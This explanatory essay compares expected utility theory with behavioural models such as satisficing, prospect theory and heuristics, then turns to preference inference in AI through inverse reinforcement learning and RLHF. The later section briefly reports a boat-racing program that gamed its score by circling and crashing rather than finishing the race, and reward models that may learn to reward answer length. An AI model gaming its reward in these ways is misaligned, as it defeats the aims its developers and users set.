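# Modelling agents: behavioural science compared with utility-based models in AI

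## What a model of an agent is, and the two kinds compared here

In economics, psychology and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. A model of an agent is a simplified account of how it chooses what to do in a given situation. Economists model shoppers and firms, sociologists model employees and ministries, and people who work on AI safety model AI systems, including ones not yet built. The models fall broadly into two families. In a utility-based model, the agent assigns a number to every outcome and picks the option whose outcomes score highest on average. In a behavioural model, the modeller starts from patterns researchers have observed in how people or organisations decide, such as rules of thumb, norms, roles and routines.

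In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call any entity an agent if it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. This includes people, companies, governments and AI systems. They give the example of a driver who sees someone walking straight up to a crosswalk and can infer that the pedestrian wants to cross, which is quicker than working out where the leg movements will end. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) treat agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions, including planning, learning and autonomy, so a robot vacuum cleaner scores low rather than being ruled out as an agent. Neither definition determines which kind of model to use.

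A behavioural researcher asked AI safety researchers how the models in their field differ from those in behavioural and social science, and what justifies each. The question was a comment on a forum post announcing a 2022 fellowship from PIBBSS, which Ammann (2022), in *PIBBSS*, describes as an initiative for bringing knowledge about intelligent behaviour in natural systems into AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. The person who replied called it a very good question and admitted to having no completely satisfying answer.

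### Four uses of a model

On a Thursday afternoon, an engineer at a software company gets a message that sales has promised a customer the new version by Friday. The last batch of tests needs another week, and the release cannot go out without her approval. Several people might want a model of her, for different purposes.

Her manager wants to predict whether she will approve, and cares only that the prediction is accurate. A colleague building her a software assistant wants to infer her aims from her past approvals. He can't use a model that predicts well but gets her aims wrong, because the assistant will act on those aims. The head of engineering wants to design a new approval procedure and needs to know how she would respond to it before it exists. Someone on the risk committee wants to reason about an extreme case, an approver who never tires, works a thousand times faster and puts punctual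 delivery above everything else. Nobody has observed such an approver, so this reasoning has to start from assumptions.

All four uses appear in work on AI. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt study prediction, asking what an outsider can conclude about an AI agent's choices once its environment changes. They call an AI "weakly predictable" if the outsider can prove that at least one action is sub-optimal, so a prediction may only rule out a single action. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* combines inference with design. Its procedure elicits a user's choices under uncertainty, fits a model of the user's attitude to risk, and then uses the model to pick the AI's actions. Naudé (2023) also discusses design in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, quoting Parkes and Wellman's remark that AI researchers "aim to construct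 a synthetic homo economicus", the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. The extreme case is an AI system far more capable than any person.

### Utility and expected utility

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, decision theorists today mostly treat utility as a measure of preference, and someone who would rather give to charity than eat lavish dinners has a utility function too. The numbers need not represent money or pleasure, and the preferences need not be selfish.

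When outcomes are uncertain, the agent compares options by expected utility, the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For an option A with possible outcomes 1 to n:

EU(A) = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + … + pₙ × uₙ

Here p is the probability of an outcome if the agent picks A, and u is the utility of that outcome. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the engineer assigns a utility of 10 to a release that goes out on Friday and works, 0 to one that goes out on Friday and fails, and 7 to a tested release a week late. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious fault, approving the Friday release has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Waiting has a utility of 7, so she approves. If she thinks the chance is above 30%, she waits. At 40%, for example, approving has an expected utility of 6.

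Her choice depends on more than how she ranks the outcomes. If the late release had a utility of 9 instead of 7, the ranking of the three outcomes would stay the same, but she would wait even at 20%. Only the scale is arbitrary, as it is for temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number or adding the same amount to each never changes a decision.

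One way to get such numbers is to infer them from what an agent chooses, not from what it says. This approach is called revealed preference. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, trace the theory to the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 responded to the difficulty of measuring utility by inferring preferences from what people buy. If the engineer approves at a 20% risk, then a late release is worth at most 8 to her. But this inference depends on her believing that the risk is 20%. If she thought the chance of a fault was only 2%, she would approve even if a late release were worth 9 to her.

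John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a more fundamental answer in 1944. They started from an agent's preferences between gambles and laid down four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between A and C is worse than B.
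- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble with A among its prizes is better than the same gamble with B in A's place.

Their theorem is that an agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of scale. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

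The engineer's case illustrates the idea behind the proof. The modeller assigns her best outcome a utility of 1 and her worst a utility of 0. By continuity, she finds some gamble between the two exactly as good as a late release. If that gamble has a 70% chance of the best outcome, the late release has a utility of 0.7. By independence, the modeller can then replace every outcome inside a complicated gamble with its matching gamble between best and worst. This reduces the complicated gamble to one overall chance of the best outcome, which is its expected utility.

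An agent can break any of the axioms. Li grants that completeness is an idealisation, since people sometimes find options hard to compare. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A breaks transitivity. This exposes it to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off. An engineer who would not accept even a tiny chance of a fault for the sake of punctuality breaks continuity. Such preferences, in which one concern always comes before another, are called "lexicographic", and Korinek and Balwit give them as an example that no utility function can represent. Independence is the most disputed axiom, and experiments in which people's choices violated it helped to prompt prospect theory, a behavioural model of choice under risk.

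Some AI safety researchers favour the theorem, and the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, has an entry on it by Demski. The theorem is attractive for extreme cases because anyone who accepts the axioms for some future system can draw a conclusion about its behaviour without having observed it.

### When the result depends on someone else

So far, the result has depended only on the engineer's choice and chance. Now suppose a colleague on another team also has an unfinished release, and the two are competing for the same launch date. Each can finish the tests or rush. The first number in each cell is the engineer's utility and the second is the colleague's.

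| | Colleague finishes tests | Colleague rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer finishes tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Engineer rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. If both finish the tests, either could go from 3 to 4 by rushing, so that is not an equilibrium. If both rush, either would fall from 2 to 1 by testing instead, so that is an equilibrium, and it is the only one in the table. The model therefore predicts that both will rush, although both would be happier if both tested.

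In this game the prediction assumes little about the players, since rushing gives each of them a better result whatever the other does. In many other games each player must also guess correctly what the other will do, and the prediction depends more on the assumption that they do.

### Bounded rationality and satisficing

In a utility-based model, an engineer knows her options, their possible outcomes, the probabilities and what each outcome is worth to her. A real engineer may have to decide by a deadline without knowing all of this. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the political scientist Herbert Simon set out to replace the "global rationality" of economic theory with a kind of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity living creatures have. This is called bounded rationality, which means making decisions with limited information, time and computing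 power. It differs from irrationality because the people in this model do intend to choose well.

The best-known mechanism in the theory is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. He receives offers one at a time and takes the first that meets his threshold. To set the ideal threshold, he would need almost complete information about the chances of every later offer. Without it, he starts high and adjusts as offers arrive. The threshold, or "aspiration level", rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

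Searching for a clearly good option instead of the best one can greatly reduce the calculation needed. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations. In the two positions he tried, he had to examine fewer than 100 to find a clearly good move.

A satisficing engineer might want a release that has no known crash and reaches the customer on Friday. The first plan she thinks of, releasing to a tenth of the users, meets both conditions, so she stops there, even though a later one might have been better. The order in which options come up can therefore determine what a satisficer chooses, whereas it makes no difference to an expected utility maximiser. An observer can use this to tell the two apart.

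Economists reply by counting thinking as a cost. On this view, the engineer stops when another hour of search would cost more than it is likely to bring, so she is still a maximiser. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) accepted that the mathematics works, and he had published a version of it himself. But he objected that estimating the costs and returns of further search adds another hard calculation to a situation already too complex for her. He also allowed that satisficing with a well-adjusted aspiration level might match optimal choice in the long run. The two models would then differ most in situations that are new to the agent.

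Naudé points out that AI systems are also boundedly rational, because they have finite resources however fast they are.

### Norms and organisations

A satisficer still thinks about a few consequences, but someone who follows a social norm may not think about any. A social norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow because they believe others follow it and expect them to. If nobody on the engineer's team signs off untested code, she may also refuse, without weighing the consequences, and she would refuse just as firmly if the chance of a fault fell from 20% to 2%. She could change her mind if she learned that everyone else had started signing.

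Expected utility theory allows a modeller to account for this by subtracting some utility for the disapproval of colleagues. But if the modeller chooses how much to subtract after seeing what she did, the model can't predict behaviour, because it could be made to fit anything she did.

An organisation such as a company is not obviously a single agent, because its members can want and know different things, and perhaps none of them makes the decision that outsiders attribute to the whole. Chai and Railton hold that an organised group can both consist of agents and be capable of agency itself. That seems right, though it leaves open when a group counts as an agent.

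Simon's doubts went back to Milwaukee in the 1930s, where the school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the programme's aims but argued continually over how much to spend on maintenance and how much on supervising children's play. They couldn't settle it the way Simon had learned from his economics books, by balancing the return on one against the return on the other, because nobody could measure those returns. One saw a playground as a patch of green in a grey city, and the other as a place where children could play together under adult guidance. Simon formalised this difficulty in the 1955 article. If a group's payoff is a list of what each member gets, one outcome can be better for some members and worse for others, so the group has no complete ranking to maximise and von Neumann and Morgenstern's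 completeness condition fails.

As a member of an organisation, the engineer may never consider whether the company should release the software. She signs a form to confirm that her component passed its checks, which it did. The security team signs its own form, and a manager counts the signatures. The company then releases the software with a 20% chance of a serious fault, although nobody has decided that this risk is acceptable.

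Researchers have begun to apply this style of explanation to machines. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) proposes studying AI agents much as behavioural researchers study people and animals, through systematic observation and experiment, with attention to the agents' roles, incentives and peers.

### Descriptive, normative and "as-if" models

How to judge each of these models of the engineer depends on whether its author offers it as descriptive, an account of how agents choose, or normative, an account of how they ought to choose. Expected utility theory has been used in both ways, and evidence against it in one role need not count against it in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the theory makes faulty predictions about many real-life choices, but that this does not settle whether people should follow it.

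In AI the two roles overlap, because a designer can try to build a machine that follows a normative theory. How closely the machine then follows it is a factual question. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi consider perfect rationality an unrealistic target in most environments and prefer what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls bounded optimality, roughly the best behaviour a machine can achieve with the computing power it has.

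Expected utility theory can also be applied to people more cautiously. In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage wrote that individuals "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility", and they denied that it matters whether anyone really does. An as-if model of this sort is a tool for getting the choices right, whereas a process model describes the steps by which the agent reaches them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem fits the as-if reading well because, as Moscati (2023) points out in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, the agent in their version of the theory simply has preferences between gambles, and the utility function plays no part in the decision.

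Simon rejected Friedman's argument that the only valid test of such assumptions is whether they predict well at the level of whole markets. He answered that "we do have microscopes", meaning that researchers can watch people and firms decide. He added that successful predictions about markets often don't distinguish between the theories. People generally buy less of a good when its price rises, as utility maximisation implies, but the economist Gary Becker had shown that many other decision rules, some of them quite irrational, lead to the same result. Friedman had also compared his method to the law of falling bodies, which works well even though it ignores air resistance. Simon replied that the law works well only where air resistance hardly matters, so the example doesn't justify assumptions that are far from the truth.

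Moscati has since made the same complaint about behavioural models. People who build these models, and models based on rules of thumb, usually present them as process models. He argues that the mental operations in them are also too demanding for people to carry out, consciously or unconsciously, so these models are only as-if too. He does not mean this as an attack, since he thinks as-if modelling is respectable. His main cases are formal models of choice between gambles, where his argument is more convincing than it would be for a model of a man with one acceptable price in mind. Even so, the fact that a rule of thumb fits someone's choices is not by itself evidence that they used it.

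An as-if model, which predicts choices without describing how they are made, is enough to forecast what the engineer will do next Friday if it has a good record and conditions are the same as last Friday. Design is harder, because models that may have agreed on every past release can disagree once the approval form changes. Suppose the head of engineering adds a safer choice at the bottom of the form, a release that reverts automatically at the first sign of trouble. A maximiser will take it if it is the best option. A satisficer who has found something acceptable higher up will not read that far, and a follower of norms will wait to see whether anyone else chooses it.

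## Choices between gambles: expected utility against prospect theory

The engineer with the Friday deadline was hard to model because an outsider has to guess how likely she thinks a fault is. In an experiment with gambles, the experimenter removes that guesswork by stating every amount of money and every probability, and the participant picks an option. Researchers have run such experiments since the late 1940s, and they have compared expected utility theory with its behavioural rivals more carefully on gambles than on any other kind of decision.

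### The Allais pattern

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published pairs of choices in which most people contradict expected utility theory. In *Prospect Theory*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1979) used a simple version with two problems.

| Problem | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 80% chance of 4,000, otherwise nothing | 20% |
| 1 | B: 3,000 for certain | 80% |
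| 2 | C: 20% chance of 4,000, otherwise nothing | 65% |
| 2 | D: 25% chance of 3,000, otherwise nothing | 35% |

Either majority choice makes sense alone. As Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, point out, the trouble comes from combining them. Give winning nothing a utility of 0, which is allowed because the scale is arbitrary. Then:

B over A requires u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000).

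C over D requires 0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000). Dividing both sides by 0.25 gives 0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000).

The two conditions contradict each other, so no utility function fits both majority choices, whatever the person's attitude to risk. Problem 2 divides every chance of winning in Problem 1 by four, which under the independence axiom should not change which option a person prefers.

Allais's example, which *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* gives in dollars, uses larger sums. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Removing an 89% chance of $1 million from both options leaves an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and most people then prefer the chance of $5 million. If getting nothing again has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × u($1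 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second requires it to be smaller.

One reply is that people who turn down a certain million and then win nothing would feel regret, so "nothing" is a worse outcome in the first choice than in the second. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) report a relevant test in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. They asked 156 money managers to choose between $25,000 whatever the stock market did the next day and a gamble on the Dow Jones index. The gamble paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose further. Here 68% took the safe option. In a second problem, both options paid nothing if the index rose by less than 30 points and were otherwise unchanged, and 77% took the riskier one. Between the two problems, 53% of the managers switched from the safe option to the riskier one, although the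 change affected only an event in which both options paid the same and so did not alter the regret either choice could cause.

### Prospect theory

Like expected utility theory, Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory multiplies the value of each possible outcome by a weight and adds the results. But in prospect theory, people value gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, rather than their total wealth. Each value is multiplied by a decision weight, which can differ from the stated probability.

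The textbook Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, in its section *Prospect Theory*, illustrates the reference point with Anthony, who has $1 million, and Betty, who has $4 million. Each can choose between an even chance of ending up with $1 million or $4 million and the certainty of ending up with $2 million. Both face the same possible final outcomes, so expected utility theory predicts the same choice if they share a utility function. But $2 million is a gain for Anthony and a loss for Betty, so prospect theory predicts that he will take the certain sum and she will gamble.

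Tversky and Kahneman put numbers on the theory in 1992. They had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between a gamble and a series of sure amounts, over three one-hour sessions, and fitted the functions to each student separately. With the median parameters, the value of a gain or loss x is:

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss

The exponent of 0.88 makes each extra dollar count slightly less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 is loss aversion: a loss counts for more than twice as much as a gain of the same size. The weight of a probability p is:

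w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c), where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses

For gains, this formula turns a 1% chance into a weight of about 0.06 and an 80% chance into about 0.61, while certainty keeps a weight of 1. (Gambles with several gains or several losses need an extra step, in which the formula applies to cumulative probabilities.)

These functions reproduce both majorities in the 1979 problems. In Problem 1, the 80% chance of 4,000 has a value of about 898, against 1,148 for the certain 3,000. In Problem 2, the 20% chance of 4,000 has a value of about 386, against about 334 for the 25% chance of 3,000. Lowering the probability from certainty to 80% reduces the weight by 39%, whereas lowering it from 25% to 20% reduces the weight by only about 10%.

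Now take an even chance to win $150 or lose $100. On average it pays 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 100 = $25. In prospect theory:

- The gain has a value of 150^0.88 ≈ 82.2 and a weight of 0.42, which contributes about +34.6.
- The loss has a value of −2.25 × 100^0.88 ≈ −129.5 and a weight of 0.45, which contributes about −58.8.

The total is about −24, below the 0 for doing nothing, so the model predicts that people refuse. This is due to loss aversion, because if the factor of 2.25 were 1, the total would be about +8 and the model would predict acceptance.

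A person with a curved utility function for wealth could also refuse this gamble, but the curve would have to be implausibly steep. Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed expected utility in 1738, suggested that utility grows with the logarithm of wealth. Someone with that function would refuse only if they owned less than $300 in total.

The students' answers agreed with the prediction, though not with its exact size. When they were asked how much they would have to win to accept an even chance of losing $100, their median answer was $202. The formula with the median parameters gives about $274.

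Prospect theory also describes how people's attitudes to risk depend on whether an outcome is likely. The median student valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14, nearly three times its average payoff, but valued a 95% chance at only $78, less than its average payoff of $95. For losses the attitudes reversed. Students treated a 5% chance of losing $100 like a certain loss of $8, and a 95% chance like a certain loss of $84. So people take risks for unlikely gains, as when they buy lottery tickets, and pay to avoid unlikely losses, as when they buy insurance. The full pattern appeared in 22 of the 25 students, but individual choices were much noisier. When students valued the same gamble in two different sessions, the correlation between their answers averaged only 0.55, which limits how well any theory could predict one person's next choice.

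### Rules of thumb without trade-offs

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues think prospect theory repairs expected utility theory, which they would rather replace. Prospect theory still assumes that people weigh every outcome and add up the results, or behave as if they did. Gigerenzer and his colleagues instead propose "fast and frugal" heuristics, simple rules that use little information and can work well in the environments they suit. In some prediction tasks, rules that consult one cue at a time and stop at the first decisive one have matched or beaten methods that weigh all the evidence.

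Brandstätter and colleagues proposed such a rule for gambles, the priority heuristic. For two gambles with no losses and at most two outcomes each, it has three steps:

1. Compare the smallest gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, take the gamble whose smallest gain is higher.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of ending up with the smallest gain. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble where that chance is lower.
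3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the largest gain.

In Problem 1 the smallest gains are 0 and 3,000. They differ by far more than the rule's threshold of 500, which is a tenth of the largest gain (400) rounded, so the person takes the certain 3,000 without considering probabilities. In Problem 2 both smallest gains are 0, and the chances of getting nothing, 80% and 75%, are too close to decide, so the person goes for the 4,000. Both predictions match the majority's choices, and the rule uses no utility function or decision weights. Brandstätter and colleagues regard the overweighting of small probabilities as an interpretation of the observed choices that comes from assuming people multiply gains by decision weights.

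The heuristic can also produce circular choices. In one set of five gambles, most people preferred A to B, B to C, C to D, D to E, and E to A, as the heuristic predicts. Prospect theory can't predict this circle, because it gives each of these gambles a fixed value, and fixed values always produce a consistent ranking. A person who chose this way could become a money pump, paying a little for each swap to a preferred gamble until they were back with the one they started with.

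The rule has a limited range, however. Suppose someone can have $9 for certain or a 1% chance of $100. The smallest gains differ by less than $10 and the chances of the smallest gain by one percentage point, so the rule picks the gamble, even though it pays only $1 on average. Brandstätter and colleagues exclude such cases, where the expected values are strikingly different, and offer the heuristic only as a model of difficult choices. The restriction is reasonable, but they still have to explain how people recognise an easy choice without first estimating what the gambles are worth.

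*Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* reports an experiment on easy problems in which simple rules that make trade-offs, such as giving every outcome equal weight, predicted choices well. It also cites a study in which people described their thinking aloud. Those who chose the option with the higher expected value had rarely calculated expected values, and often made remarks like "$900 is a lot more than $125".

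### Pay, experience and markets

Some economists accept these results and still use expected utility theory to describe behaviour outside the laboratory. They argue that participants had too little money at stake to think hard, and that competition in real markets eliminates the mistakes.

Tversky and Kahneman report that all the major violations of expected utility theory appear both with and without real payments, which weakens the argument that people would follow the theory if money were at stake. In one of their studies, 98 Stanford students chose between bets on a football game, knowing that one in ten of them would be paid according to a choice they had made. The most common pair of choices, made by 46% of them, violated the independence axiom. Stakes in such experiments are usually small compared with people's incomes, so this doesn't rule out that people follow the theory more closely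 when a house or a pension is at risk.

The results from the money managers suggest that professional experience does not eliminate the violations either. Experienced oil executives also showed the mixture of caution and risk-taking that prospect theory predicts, though the sums were hypothetical. But neither group made the same choice many times and saw the results. Nearly all the evidence in this section comes from gambles described to participants, and people who learn the odds by trying an option repeatedly may behave differently.

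The market argument is harder to test with experiments on individuals, because it is about prices. If some investors overpay for safety, others can profit by selling it to them, and this may bring the price close to what expected utility theory implies even though many investors violate the theory. That would justify using the theory for some market prices, but it would not help predict what a particular investor will do.

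### Nearly ten thousand choice problems

Researchers designed most of the problems above to make theories disagree, so a theory could fail on all of them and still predict choices between ordinary gambles well. Until recently nobody could check this properly, because influential studies used a few dozen problems and the largest dataset had fewer than 300.

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected people's choices between gambles on 9,831 problems and paid participants based on one randomly selected choice. They then fitted neural networks, programs that learn a function from examples, to these choices. One network had to follow expected utility theory but could learn whatever utility function fitted best. Another could also learn a probability-weighting function, as in prospect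 theory. A third did not have to follow any theory. They tested the networks on problems not used in the fitting.

| Model | Problems where it predicted the majority choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, learned functions | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% |

Expected utility and prospect theory differ by less than one percentage point in the share of majority choices they predict, a surprisingly small gap after four decades of argument. This is partly because the expected utility model already shared two features with prospect theory. Its utility function applied to the amounts won or lost, not to total wealth, and the best-fitting curve treated gains and losses differently. The comparison therefore mostly measures what probability weighting adds. Peterson and colleagues found much less overweighting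 of unlikely outcomes than earlier studies had, partly because their problems covered a much wider range. The measure is also coarse, since a model scores the same whether 51% or 95% of people chose the option it predicted.

None of 21 other well-known theories beat prospect theory on these data. Prospect theory and expected utility theory both assume that a gamble has the same value whatever the alternative is. Dropping that assumption produced the largest improvement. The value people gave one gamble depended on the other gamble, especially its possible payoffs.

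The mixture model captures most of this in a form that researchers can inspect. It has two utility functions, one with loss aversion and one without, and two weighting functions, one that overweights small probabilities and one that leaves probabilities unchanged. It blends them differently depending on the pair of gambles, and handles separately any case where one gamble is better in every respect. This gives some support to Gigerenzer's general view that people use different strategies for different problems, although the components resemble expected utility and prospect theory more than his rules.

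### Centaur and its critics

A still more flexible approach is to drop theories of choice altogether. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model trained to predict text. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments in plain English, including the instructions, what each participant saw and what each one chose. They then trained the model further on these records, which covered 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, to produce Centaur. The experiments cover memory, learning and categorisation as well as gambles, and they include the problems that Peterson and colleagues had collected.

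Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by the probability it assigned to the choices these people made, using an error measure where lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44 on average. Specialised models from psychology, including a version of prospect theory, scored 0.56, and Llama without the extra training scored 0.58. This means Centaur typically assigned about a 64% probability to the choice a person made, compared with about 57% for the specialised models. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

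Centaur also did well on some tasks that were new to it. When researchers turned an experiment about spaceships into one about magic carpets, it scored 0.51 against 0.61 for a specialised model, where lower is better. It beat Llama on a test of logical reasoning, a subject Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data.

Psychologists have objected less to these scores than to Binz and colleagues' claim that they are a step towards a unified theory of the mind. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur leads away from such a theory because it proposes no mechanism. A serious theory of memory rules out some patterns, such as memories becoming easier to recall over time, but Centaur could learn to predict that pattern as readily as the real one if the data contained it. In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based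 Computational Models* (2026), the same group adds that Centaur does one task 160 times, continuing a story about somebody in an experiment, rather than taking part in 160 different experiments.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tested whether predicting human behaviour well is evidence of human-like thinking. They gave a standard learning task on which Centaur had done well to other language models that had no special training on it, only information about its structure. Some fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur did. If quite different systems can fit the behaviour equally well, a good fit is weak evidence about how people do the task.

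Earlier studies had found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when researchers removed the instructions or left only the participant's past choices. This also raised the suspicion that it barely uses the content of the experiments and might simply be continuing a sequence. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, checked this on a larger set of experiments with smaller models trained on the same data. They replaced the details of what participants saw, and of the feedback they got, with generic placeholders. The models lost 75.7% of what they had gained from training and did worse than chance, so at least these smaller models do use the content of the experiment.

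Oh and Gobet also tested the effect of size by training fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. On new participants in familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur if training could change enough of the smaller model. Size mattered much more on eighteen experiments that were not in the training data. Among the eight models they compared most closely, the gap between best and worst was 0.028 on the familiar experiments and 0.244 on the unfamiliar ones. Only three of the fourteen trained models did better on the unfamiliar experiments than a 14-billion-parameter model with no training on human choices.

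Oh and Gobet agree that such models are not theories, but recommend using them as benchmarks. Their accuracy gives an estimate of how much of people's behaviour in an experiment can be predicted, and so of how much a theory still misses. Binz and colleagues used Centaur in this way on an experiment in which people chose between two products using expert ratings. They examined the choices that Centaur predicted and a simpler model missed, and found an understandable blend of two rules of thumb that fitted the data as well as Centaur did.

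If the only goal is to predict choices between gambles, the best model depends on the gambles and the data. Expected utility with a loss-averse curve is a decent first guess for a broad range of problems. Prospect theory is much safer when the gambles involve certainty or very small probabilities. A trained network beats both if it has thousands of similar choices to learn from, but it may not be as accurate on unfamiliar experiments as on familiar ones.

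### How people ought to choose

None of these scores shows whether a person who refuses an even chance to win $150 or lose $100 should reconsider. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* describes two main lines of argument for maximising expected utility. The first appeals to the axioms. If independence is a requirement of rationality, the people who choose B and C in the 1979 problems are making a mistake, however many of them there are. The second appeals to long-run results. Someone offered the $150 gamble a hundred times would gain $2,500 on average by always accepting, with a less than 2% chance of losing money overall.

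The long-run argument is persuasive for small, repeated bets, and people who refuse each one because it feels like a loss are probably costing themselves money. The argument is weaker for a one-time choice, or for a loss that would leave someone unable to bet again.

*Risk Alignment* also questions whether rationality requires neutrality about risk. It compares a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 with one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected value of 4.5, but nearly everyone would see them as very different bets. If the amounts are dollars, expected utility theory can explain the difference, since a ruinous loss can have an extremely low utility. The example counts against the theory only if the amounts are units of utility, and probably nobody has reliable intuitions about losing a million of those.

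The disagreement has practical consequences for software that acts on someone's behalf. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* accepts that prospect theory predicts people's choices better but adopts utility theory for its artificial agents, though it says an agent dealing with people should take into account how they reason. *Risk Alignment* distinguishes an AI that stands in for its user, which should copy the user's attitude to risk, from one that serves as a tool for getting good results, whose attitude to risk the developer may set. If offered the $150 gamble on behalf of a typical user, the stand-in would decline and the tool might well accept. Which of them serves the user better depends on whether the user's refusal is a mistake or a preference, which can't be determined even from ten million recorded choices.

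## Working out what a person wants from what they do

An AI system that learns people's aims by watching them can easily take a mistake for a preference. Developers build such systems anyway, because writing the aims down by hand often goes wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions, for example, a program that learned to play a boat-racing game for points. It never finished the course, because it could score highly by driving in circles and crashing.

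### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the utility of a course of action is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones counting for less. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer, normally a program, starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. This is roughly the machine-learning version of revealed preference.

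Some engineers use the method only to copy a skill, such as driving, and don't mind if the inferred rewards are wrong as long as the car drives well. The problems described below arise when the observer is meant to learn what the person really wants, so that it can pursue those aims in new situations or more competently than the person can.

The observer needs a list of candidate reward functions and a behavioural model, here meaning any rule that links rewards to actions. For each candidate, it calculates how probable the observed actions would have been, and it favours the candidates that make them probable. The simplest rule is that people always take the best action, but then a single slip can rule out the true reward function. Most researchers therefore allow for random error. Their usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences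 in AI Alignment*, write as:

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

The probability that a person makes a given choice is proportional to the exponential of β times that choice's expected utility. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. If one of two options has an expected utility 1 higher than the other, a person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time and a person with β = 5 takes it 99% of the time.

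The formula is easy to calculate with, and it sensibly treats big mistakes as rarer than small ones. But it gives each option a utility that doesn't depend on the other options, and Peterson and colleagues' data on gambles contradict that.

Developers use the same formula to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to a question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r, on the assumption that:

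P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β = 1. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model but learns from the same kind of comparisons. If hurried raters tend to pick the longer answer without checking it, both methods will treat length as something people want.

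### A wrong inference

Suppose a woman decides every night whether to watch another episode of a series or go to bed. On reflection, she values a rested morning at 3 and the episode at 2. At eleven at night, however, she discounts anything that comes tomorrow to a fifth of its value, so the rested morning counts for only 0.6. If she otherwise follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the odds of her watching are exp(2 − 0.6) to 1, or about 4 to 1, which means she watches on about 80% of nights.

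An observer that assumes β = 1 and doesn't know she is short-sighted works backwards from those odds. Odds of 4 to 1 require exp(difference) = 4, so the difference is ln 4, about 1.39. The observer infers that the episode is worth 1.39 more to her than the rested morning, when it is worth 1 less. An assistant acting on this inference would start the next episode for her.

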